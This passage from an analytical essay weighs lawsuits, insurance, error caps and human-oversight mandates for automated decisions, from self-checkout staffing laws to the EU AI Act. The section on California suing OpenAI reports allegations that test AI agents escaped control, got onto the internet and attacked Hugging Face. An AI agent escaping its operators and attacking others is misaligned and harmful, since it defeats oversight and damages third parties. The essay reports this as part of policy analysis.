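Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Paying people to read the chatbot's conversations would have cost far more, so the ruling gave the airline little reason to do it unless it expected many other customers to sue.

### Lawsuits or rules in advance?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether society does better by letting victims sue or by regulating in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to run. The article long predates today's AI, and the answers differ between AI systems.

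Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation where deployers know their own risks best. A drive-through chain can work out when its staff should listen in on the AI, and a regulator's single rule for every restaurant would often be wrong. But many deployers haven't measured their failure rates, and the provider may know more about the system than they do. A regulator that can demand data from all these companies might know more than any one of them.

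Most companies can afford a wrong refund, but one as short of money as Presto or Rite Aid might not be able to pay for a serious injury. When one error could cost more than the deployer owns, the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough to make it count the full harm.

The main weakness of liability for AI errors is probably that the people harmed are unlikely to sue. They first have to notice the harm, learn that an automated system caused it and decide a claim is worth the trouble. Rite Aid didn't tell customers it was using face recognition, and a rejected job applicant may never find out that a machine made the decision, let alone that it was wrong.

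Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts spend money only when someone sues, while regulators have to inspect careful companies too. This advantage disappears when losses are small and common. A lawyer's fee would quickly use up a $100 claim, but if a million people lose $10 each, a regulator can pursue the $10 million in one case.

Judged by these conditions, liability is suited to cases where a large hospital chain's AI visibly injures a patient. Regulation is suited to harms that are hidden, thinly spread or large enough to bankrupt the deployer. Many deployers cause both kinds of harm, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using the two together is generally best.

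### When one victim in twenty claims

Suppose each wrong decision costs its victim $100, the company bears no other cost, and only one victim in 20 files a claim. The company then pays an average of $5 per error, or 5% of the harm. If human review costs $2 per decision and catches 80% of errors, it saves the company money only when more than half of the decisions are wrong.

In principle, a court could restore the incentive by awarding more than the loss. If a share k of victims claim and each receives D, the company pays an average of kD per error. This equals the harm, L, when

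D = L/k.

If one in 20 victims claimed, damages would have to be $2,000, or 20 times the $100 loss. Only 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed UnitedHealth's denials. If victims claimed at that rate, damages would have to be 500 times the loss.

Courts rarely award anything close to 20 times the loss. Ordinary damages are meant to put the claimant back where they were, so $2,000 for a $100 loss looks like a windfall. Punitive damages can go beyond the loss, but courts generally keep them for malicious or reckless behaviour, which a company with few complaints may not have shown. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional, and reaching 20 times the loss would take a multiple of 19.

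A court would also have to know k. If it assumes that one victim in 20 claims when one in five does, the company pays four times the harm, and may check far too much or withdraw a useful service. The size of the award would also change k, since more people will claim $2,000 than $100.

Another approach is automatic compensation, where the company pays everyone affected by an error without waiting for them to claim. This works well when records show who lost what. For example, a bank that discovers its system has been miscalculating a fee can find and refund every affected account. But automatic compensation can't help the victims of errors that nobody has found, and having to pay for each error it finds gives a company a reason to stop looking.

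An outside auditor could get around this by sampling. Suppose the auditor checks a random 5% of the company's decisions and the company pays $2,000 for every error found. If 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, an auditor who catches every error in the sample will find about 20, and the company will pay about $40,000, the same as the total harm. The multiplier is still 20, but nobody has to guess it, because the auditor chose what share of decisions to check. At $2 each, the 500 checks would cost $1,000. The method fails for decisions such as hiring, where even a careful auditor often can't tell which ones were wrong.

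### California sues OpenAI

A government can also sue when victims don't. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents it was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was both provider and deployer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and objects to the externality, saying that other people "should not be forced" to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments.

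California is suing OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than seeking damages for negligence. It wants a court to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities and alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but if the total were $400,000, changing its practices and giving up profits would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

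No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

An order to improve safeguards would work more like regulation than like damages, because a judge would choose the precautions instead of making OpenAI pay for the harm and leaving the choice to the company. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, is closer to an ordinary liability case. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit claims negligence and strict liability and asks for damages. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable, which would put his assets at risk as well as the company's.

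### Companies that can't pay

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party *judgment-proof* if it can't fully pay what it legally owes. If a company with $1 million in assets causes $10 million of harm, it will pay at most a tenth of that, even if it is strictly liable and every victim sues.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, mentions a partial offset. If an accident bankrupts a company, the money it spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to the victims. At a 50% chance of bankruptcy, an extra dollar of checks therefore costs the owners only 50 cents on average. At a chance of one in 1,000, it costs them 99.9 cents, so the offset is tiny for rare disasters.

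Compulsory insurance can do more. Suppose the company has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 million harm. Its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, but an insurer covering the full amount would have to charge at least $100,000. If $30,000 of human checks would halve the risk, they would save an uninsured company only $5,000, so it wouldn't pay for them, but they would cut an insured company's premium by $50,000. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that cared only about its own costs wouldn't pay $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Trout cites studies of environmental harm that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

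For this to work, the insurer has to notice the checks and reduce the premium. If it charges every customer the same, the company gains nothing by checking, and it loses less from an error because it is insured. Economists call this weakening of the incentive *moral hazard*. Insurers can limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's operations or refusing to cover careless companies, but they don't always do so. Trout cites critics who give examples of insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

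Insurance might also solve a problem that liability doesn't. None of the ten firms in the earlier example would pay $3,000 for a test that would help them all. An insurer that covered all ten and paid for all the harm would save $10,000 in claims from the test, so it would pay for it. Car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

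But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, not on all the harm their customers cause. If only one in 20 victims files a claim, a fair premium covers only 5% of the harm. Compulsory insurance can therefore help when a deployer couldn't pay its victims' claims, but it doesn't make the deployer count harms for which nobody sues.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, proposes requiring it only for developers of the most advanced AI, to cover catastrophes but not routine errors. Customers can already punish a company whose product harms them, so insurers can do more when the victims aren't customers. Requiring every restaurant to insure its AI ordering system would do little, because restaurants already bear most of the cost of wrong orders.

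A large insurance policy can make it harder to tell which companies are careful. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that use AI and promise to pay clients for any errors their staff miss. The promise costs less for a firm with skilled reviewers, so clients can treat it as a sign of skill. But if an insurer covers the promise without looking at the reviewers, skilled and unskilled firms pay the same for the insured part, and clients can't use that part to judge skill.

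Suppose a firm has $1 million of its own capital and an insurer can provide another $10 million. In Bauer's model, if the insurer never audits the firm, the extra money does not widen the range of jobs for which the promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones. If audits reveal the firm's true skill half the time, the range can be six times as wide as with the firm's capital alone, ignoring the insurer's markup. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a client should ask what the insurer inspected as well as how much it will pay.

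### What insurers cover now

Some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI losses. Bauer notes that policies with eight-figure limits appeared in 2025 and 2026. Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI from the general liability policies that businesses buy to cover injuries and damage to other people.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, created exclusions for generative AI with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it for injury and damage from a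 company's products and completed work.

Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions. By July 2026 more of them were asking state regulators for permission, but nobody knew how many would go ahead. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly, though she thought some would charge extra for the risk instead. In the meantime, older policies that don't mention AI may cover its errors by default. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when ordinary policies covered some attacks without mentioning them. Insurers later excluded those attacks and sold separate policies to cover them.

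The new exclusions would make little difference to the refund company, because general liability policies don't usually cover a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused refund. Professional liability policies often do cover such losses, but the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for policies that protect directors. It applies to almost any use of AI, even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

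If a company's liability insurance excludes AI, the company has to pay for its AI's errors itself. That gives a company with plenty of assets more reason to check for them, but one with few assets can lose little more than it could before, and its victims may get nothing. A separate PropertyCasualty360 (2025) article reports that ISO's changes also include an exclusion for "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages". If a court did award 20 times the loss, a company whose policy had that exclusion would have to pay the extra itself or go bankrupt.

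### Europe's new product rules

The EU is about to extend strict liability to AI, but mainly for the companies that make it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. The law applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

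This is less strict than the economists' version of strict liability, because the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. An AI system that makes very few errors might provide that safety and still injure someone.

A hospital that only buys and uses a diagnostic system isn't liable under the Directive. It can count as a manufacturer if it builds the system for its own use, sells it under its own name or substantially modifies it. If a bought system is defective and injures a patient, the provider can't pay the patient less on the grounds that the hospital had stopped reviewing the system's output. National law may let the provider recover some of the money from the hospital. Providers therefore have a reason to demand human review in their contracts, but the hospital still decides how many reviewers to employ.

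The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. A wrongly rejected job applicant or benefit claimant would have to rely on other laws.

The Directive should help more victims win claims for the harms it does cover. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. Companies can rebut these presumptions, but they can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. If the company is insolvent, member states may pay victims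 from a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive dealt with deployers more directly. It would have made it easier to sue for negligence over any harm that national law recognises. If a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as the instructions required, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a deployer's decision to skip human review still have to rely on national rules, and may have to prove both that the decision was careless and that a reviewer would have caught the error.

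## What do laws requiring human oversight achieve?

A law can also require deployers to have people supervise their systems, whether or not anyone sues. Such an *oversight mandate* can protect victims who would never have noticed an error, or who couldn't have proved that a reviewer would have caught it. But it sets the precaution in advance, so its value depends largely on whether the required supervision works. Several American cities have tried such mandates for self-checkout, and Long Beach, California, has asked its shops how they responded.

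### One employee for three machines

Since September 2025, large grocery stores and drugstores in Long Beach have had to assign one employee to every three self-checkout machines and limit customers at the machines to 15 items. According to Cal Peculiarities' *Clean up at self service checkout long beach retailer staffing ordinance* (2025), the supervising employee can't have other duties that conflict with watching the machines. LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out* adds that a store must open a staffed lane before it turns on any machine, and that customers can't use the machines to buy goods that are locked up or require identification.

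The council wanted to reduce theft, and its proposal cited a survey of 93 retailers, apparently Beck's, in which self-checkout accounted for 20% to 25% of losses. But in June 2025 the city manager told the council that Long Beach had no local data tying theft to self-checkout, because crime reports don't record how a store staffs its tills (Modica, 2025, *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*). Police had counted 753 shoplifting incidents so far that year, compared with 819 in the same period of 2024 and 417 in 2023. The city manager couldn't tell whether the recent fall came from fewer thefts, less reporting or new state laws.

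Modica also estimated that the city would need three to five more staff to enforce the rules, at a cost of $500,000 to $1 million, presumably each year. That is roughly $40,000 to $80,000 for each of the 13 or so stores affected, which might pay for another employee in every store. He strongly recommended letting people sue the stores instead, which the council did. He was assessing a stricter draft that required one employee for every two machines, and he suggested one for every three or four as a milder option.

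Many stores responded by switching the machines off. Within days, four Vons supermarkets had closed their self-checkouts, according to KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025). Donegan's *Why self-checkout lanes have been closing* describes a survey of managers and company representatives that the city released in August 2026. Ten of the 13 affected stores had fully closed their self-checkout lanes, and the other three had restricted them. Several respondents said they now had more staff around the checkouts, but they also reported longer queues, and some chains were warier of opening new shops in the city. The 15-item limit also caused trouble, because the tills count each piece of produce and each bottle deposit separately.

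The closures make sense given the example store's figures. With one attendant, self-checkout saved the store a net €93,780 a year in labour. If the store has six machines, the Long Beach ratio requires a second attendant, who costs €90,720 a year. That leaves about €3,000 to pay for the machines, even if the two attendants prevent every loss. The store could run three machines with one attendant, but each machine would have to serve an average of 27 customers an hour, and many more at busy times.

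The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show whether theft, employment or prices changed. Comparing shoplifting before and after the law wouldn't isolate the law's effect either, because shoplifting was already falling. The city could learn more by comparing its stores with branches of the same chains in nearby cities without such a law. So far, the ordinance has mostly led stores to stop using the machines rather than supervise them better.

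### Who gains from the extra staff?

The grocery workers' union UFCW Local 324 argues in *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation to Pass Safe Stores* (2025) that understaffing exposes workers to theft, hostile customers and exhausting workloads, and leaves older and disabled shoppers struggling with self-checkout machines. Its political director, Derek Smith, told LAist that some members had been watching five or six machines. Union representatives the city interviewed in 2026 said the law had lightened workloads and made stores safer.

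Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association replied that theft was a misleading reason for the law, because most employers discourage staff from confronting thieves. He also expected shopping to become less convenient and possibly more expensive. KQED's *California Grocery Prices Could Rise if This Self-Checkout Bill Passes, Grocers Argue* reports that grocers have also argued that a proposed state law could raise prices, but cited no studies.

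Rose's point about theft is only partly convincing. An attendant can remind someone about an unscanned item without confronting a thief, and having someone nearby may deter theft. The effect on prices would probably be small. In the example store, the second attendant costs 0.45% of sales, so passing the whole cost on to customers would add about 23 cents to a €50 purchase.

The union's case is stronger on frightened staff and stranded customers than on stolen goods. A shop bears the loss of stolen goods itself, so it already has a reason to hire an attendant who would save more than she costs. But it doesn't bear all the harm when an employee is frightened or a disabled customer wastes an afternoon.

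### Other cities and Rhode Island

Two more Californian cities, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, brought in similar laws in April and June 2026. Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) report in *From Long Beach to Providence* that both laws require one employee for every three machines. But the City of Costa Mesa's official summary, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, mentions only a single staffed lane and no ratio. Costa Mesa's council plans to review the results in 2027.

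Rhode Island passed the first statewide self-checkout law in June 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires grocery stores, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., to open one traditional checkout lane for every three self-checkout machines in operation. An employee who watches the machines can't also work at a till, but the Act doesn't require a store to have anyone watch them. A store running 12 machines could therefore comply with four cashiers and no attendant. The law would give customers more choice and probably create work for cashiers, but stores might catch no more missed scans.

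Penalties vary widely. In Rhode Island, a store gets a warning for its first violation and then pays a fine equal to four hours of a clerk's wages for each day it breaks the law. At $20 an hour, the fine is $80, while employing a cashier from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. costs $240. A store could save money by paying the fine, at least for the first 30 days after it receives notice. After that, the state can also treat the violation as an unlawful trade practice. In Costa Mesa, anyone who sees a violation must first give the store 15 days to correct it. If the store doesn't, a court can impose a penalty that starts at $100 for each employee of the store and rises to $1,000 per employee per day. A store with 50 employees could owe up to $50,000 a day, which may be more than enough to persuade a cautious manager to turn off the self-checkout machines.

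Proposals for similar laws were pending in mid-2026 in Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City. In October, a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one cashier for every three self-checkout machines, as Hughes reported in *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts to number of* (2026).

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many that employers, lenders, schools and courts use to make decisions about people. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, according to the legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

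Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose an employer buys a system that filters job applications. The provider might design a display that explains each rejection and a button that reverses it. The employer then has to find someone who can judge applicants, and let that person use the button. If the reviewer has to handle 1,000 rejections in an eight-hour day, even an excellent display won't help much, because each rejection gets less than half a minute.

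Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. The test is whether the reviewer can actually change the outcome. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission's draft guidelines apply the same principle to classification, so a company can't take a system out of the high-risk group by adding a person who can't overturn its output.

None of these duties applies yet, so there are no enforcement results by which to judge the two articles. Companies were due to comply with most of the duties in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is now August 2, 2028.

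Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act puts the duty to tackle automation bias in the right place. Article 14 imposes it on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, but how much a reviewer relies on the system also depends on her workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers share the duty. They also worry that providers will only display a warning about the bias. A provider might instead design the screen to make reviewers suspicious of everything, which would lead them to overrule more good decisions.

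Proving a violation could be difficult. A reviewer who approved a bad rejection may have trusted the system too much or may have agreed with it, and you can't tell which from one case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as how quickly a reviewer worked. If she approved 400 rejections in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each, and a court probably wouldn't need a psychologist to conclude that she wasn't reviewing them carefully.

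People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the employer invites three of the women and four of the men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The employer might still consider the process fair, and European discrimination law doesn't treat that threshold as decisive. A regulator who wanted to measure how often the reviewer catches errors would first have to decide whether this result was an error.

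### Doctors, managers and weekly samples

Some American laws require a person to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances.

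Software can still approve care by itself. This is sensible because an insurer pays for its own wrongful approvals but usually saves money on a wrongful denial that nobody appeals. The rule also avoids the cost of having a clinician check every approval. However, it doesn't guarantee that the clinician can judge independently. If managers expected her to stay within 1% of the software's prediction, as a news report alleged at UnitedHealth, the software would still determine most decisions even if a human made all of them.

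On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that when an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, had described it as the country's first law of its kind in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

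A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed explains how it was meant to prevent automatic approval. The reviewer had to investigate independently, for example by reading the worker's personnel file, looking at the work or interviewing witnesses. The employer couldn't use the system's output unless the reviewer corroborated it. Inaction by the reviewer would therefore protect the worker, whereas most review systems let the machine's decision stand unless the reviewer intervenes.

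Employers may still try to get around the requirement by arguing that they relied only partly on the software, or by searching a long personnel file for something to support the dismissal. But an investigation leaves a court far more notes and documents to examine than a click on an "approve" button does.

Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they wanted from California in 2026, including limits on AI in patient care. But Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the governor vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

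Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions reduces human review in stages. As Bruce reported, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and finally checks a weekly sample. If the physician catches every error and finds none in the first 100 cases, the failure rate is probably below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. These samples would be far too small for a drug that could kill someone, but this AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

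The weekly samples matter because the system or its patients could change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a physician samples 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%. The first sample has a 64% chance of containing an error, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance. If the physician notices only half of the errors, the chances of finding at least one fall to 40% and 87%. Taking a month to discover the problem might be acceptable when the prescriptions are for acne cream.

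However, a patient count doesn't measure quality. A system that made 20 mistakes in its first 100 cases would still reach the 101st patient, so the scheme protects patients only if the state acts on what the physicians find.

### The reviewer who approves everything

In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human reviewer can make a faulty system look safe and take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

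Later evidence partly supports Green. In the experiments with AI agents, reviewers missed around half of the errors. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. This suggests that medical training doesn't remove the problem, though it doesn't mean that the clinicians missed 45.5% of the AI's mistakes or that they would have done better without it.

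Bauer also points out that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would catch an error. If a court then accepts the reviewer's presence as reasonable care, the company may pay for less of the harm than it would have before the law.

One reply is that a poor reviewer can still be worth having. If a system gets 5% of refund claims wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, a $2 check prevents an average loss of $2.50. Green's criticism is stronger when the reviewer catches almost no errors, or when a legislature would have banned the system if it hadn't expected the reviewer to catch its errors.

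Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider that never tests whether its measures against automation bias work hasn't met its duty. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. This would discourage token compliance, but the research hasn't yet produced a reliable method for companies to follow, and a standard could go out of date before anyone enforced it.

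Regulators could also measure the catch rate directly by requiring companies to plant known errors among the cases that people review. If reviewers missed nearly all of them, the company couldn't count the review as a safeguard. This is close to Green's proposal that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. The blame is easier to deal with, because a law can make the company responsible for every error its reviewer misses, especially when the company decides how many cases she has to read in an hour.

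### Four ways to write the rule

Lawmakers have alternatives to requiring a person to check every case. They could set a ratio of staff to machines, cap the error rate, require companies to check random samples and publish the results, or make them compensate everyone they harm. The next table applies similar rules to 10,000 refund claims. It assumes that a wrong decision costs $100, of which the company bears $25, and that a check costs $2. It also assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors unless the table gives another figure. The totals include the harm to customers but not the cost of running the rule.

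| Rule | Total cost if the system gets 5% wrong | Total cost if it gets 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| A person checks every claim | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| A person checks every claim but catches 20% of errors | $60,000 | $28,000 |
| No more than 1% of final decisions can be wrong | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| The company checks 500 random claims and publishes the results | $49,000 | $10,600 |
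| The company compensates every victim in full | $30,000 | $10,000 |

Compulsory checking helps at a failure rate of 5% but wastes money at 1%. The cap and the duty to compensate do as well as compulsory checking at 5% and cost nothing extra at 1%, because the company checks only when it needs to. Publishing the sample makes little difference unless people act on the information. All these rules are harder to apply in practice than they appear in the table.

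**A staffing ratio** requires the regulator to know roughly how many cases one person can watch well. It fixes what the deployer spends on checks, regardless of the failure rate or the deployer's share of the harm, on the assumption that more staff will catch a larger share of failures. The rule is cheap to enforce because anyone can count the employees beside a row of machines. But a store can meet it with badly trained staff, or comply only for a few weeks after each complaint. The ratio suits places where supervision mostly means looking around. It doesn't transfer well to AI, because a single system might decide 10,000 claims a day. Checking them all at four minutes each would take 84 people, so a law would need to set a minimum review time per case. A company could satisfy that requirement by leaving each case open on a screen.

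A cap on errors lets the deployer choose the cheapest way to meet it, whether by hiring reviewers, buying a better model or sending doubtful cases to staff. The regulator can enforce the cap without knowing what a check costs, but needs to know both that cost and the harm from an error to set the cap sensibly. The penalty also has to be larger than what the deployer saves by breaking the rule, especially if the deployer bears little of the harm.

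Someone must also be able to recognise errors and count enough of them. Suppose a regulator enforces a 1% cap by examining 500 of a company's decisions and penalising it if ten or more are wrong. The regulator will wrongly penalise a company whose true error rate is exactly 1% about 3% of the time, and miss one with a 3% error rate about 7% of the time. For errors that happen once in a million cases, no practical sample would be large enough.

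Companies can get around a cap on errors by defining errors narrowly, as Presto did when it left remote workers out of its intervention rate. They can also turn away people with complicated cases, or reduce the kind of error that counts by making more of another kind. For example, a benefits agency with a cap on overpayments might refuse more eligible people. A cap therefore works best where errors are common and the right answer is clear, as with wrong payments, and it should cover errors in both directions.

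**Compulsory sampling** requires the least prior knowledge, because the regulator can use the sample to estimate the failure rate. The sample must be random, the checker must catch most errors, and someone must act on the results. Customers can leave a restaurant that publishes bad figures, so the restaurant bears more of the harm from its errors. But a benefit claimant can't choose another agency, so publishing the agency's figures will do little unless officials or voters act on them.

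A company could put easy cases in the sample, take special care over the sampled cases, or grade them leniently. Sampling would be safer if an outsider chose the cases after the company had decided them, and published separate error rates for different groups of people, since an average can hide a group that the system treats badly. Sampling isn't enough where a single error can kill, but it suits new systems with unknown failure rates and can supply the evidence for a cap or for compensation.

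**A duty to compensate** raises the deployer's share of the harm towards 100%. This gives the deployer its own reasons to measure its failure rate, find good reviewers and stop checking when checks cost more than they save. The regulator doesn't need to know what a check costs or what share of errors reviewers catch, but someone must identify the victims and put a price on their losses. Companies can avoid paying by not looking for errors, making claims tedious to file, or running the system through a subsidiary with few assets. Independent sampling would help uncover unreported errors, and compulsory insurance would help cover claims the subsidiary can't pay. The duty works much better for wrong fees, which appear in the company's records, than for wrongly rejected job applications.

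Lawmakers can combine these rules. For acne prescriptions, Utah requires physicians to review samples and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm.

### When a mandate helps

A mandate to check every case does some good only if the deployer wouldn't have checked anyway and the checks are worth more than they cost. Let g be the catch rate of reviewers whom the law forces a company to employ. It may be lower than d, the catch rate of reviewers the company would hire for its own benefit, because a company that doesn't want the checks has little reason to make them good ones. Let e be the cost of enforcing the law, per case. Requiring a check is worthwhile when

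pgL > c + e.

The deployer won't check of its own accord when

pdsL < c.

The mandate therefore helps when the failure rate is in the range

(c + e) / (gL) < p < c / (dsL).

Below that range, the checks cost more than they save, and above it the company would check even without the law. The next table gives the range for the refund company, with an enforcement cost of 25 cents per claim and a voluntary catch rate of 80%.

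| Company's share of the harm | Catch rate under the mandate | Failure rates at which the mandate helps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 2.8% to 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 5.6% to 10% |
| 25% | 20% | None |
| 10% | 40% | 5.6% to 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 2.8% to 3.1% |

The range exists only if

g > ds(1 + e/c).

For the law to help with the company that bears 25% of the harm, the required reviewers must catch more than 22.5% of errors. If the company bore only 5%, a catch rate above 4.5% would be enough, but only at some high failure rates. Requiring even quite poor oversight can therefore be worthwhile when a deployer bears almost none of the harm and its system is often wrong.

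Stolen groceries are at the other extreme. If a shop bears 90% of the loss and its own choice of attendants would catch 80% of missed scans, a law requiring attendants would improve on that choice only if they caught more than 81%. On these figures, stolen goods alone can't justify a staffing law, which would also need to prevent enough of the harm to workers, customers and the police.

Effective liability narrows the range in the same way. If lawsuits make the refund company bear 80% of the harm instead of 25%, a mandate adds almost nothing. Mandates are most useful where Shavell's conditions for relying on lawsuits aren't met, either because victims don't notice the harm or can't prove its cause, or because the company can't pay damages.

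The calculation also assumes that the company keeps using AI once it has to pay for checks. The refund company might instead stop using AI, and ten stores in Long Beach made a similar choice. Suppose the AI costs $2 per claim and gets 5% wrong, while deciding a claim by hand costs $3. The company still bears $25 of each $100 error, and a check still costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

| | Cost to the company per claim | Cost to everyone per claim |
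|---|---|---|
| AI without checks | $3.25 | $7.00 |
| AI with checks | $4.25 | $5.00 |
| Staff who get 3% wrong | $3.75 | $6.00 |
| Staff who get 4.5% wrong | $4.13 | $7.50 |

Without a law, the company uses the AI and skips the checks. If the law requires a check on every AI decision, the company goes back to its staff, because they cost it less than checked AI. It does this whether the staff get 3% or 4.5% of claims wrong. At 3%, the total cost falls by $1 per claim, though checked AI would have lowered it further. At 4.5%, the total cost rises by 50 cents per claim, though checked AI would have lowered it by $2. A legislature that wants the benefit of checked AI therefore has to know how often people make the same mistakes, and the law may have to require checks on people's decisions too.
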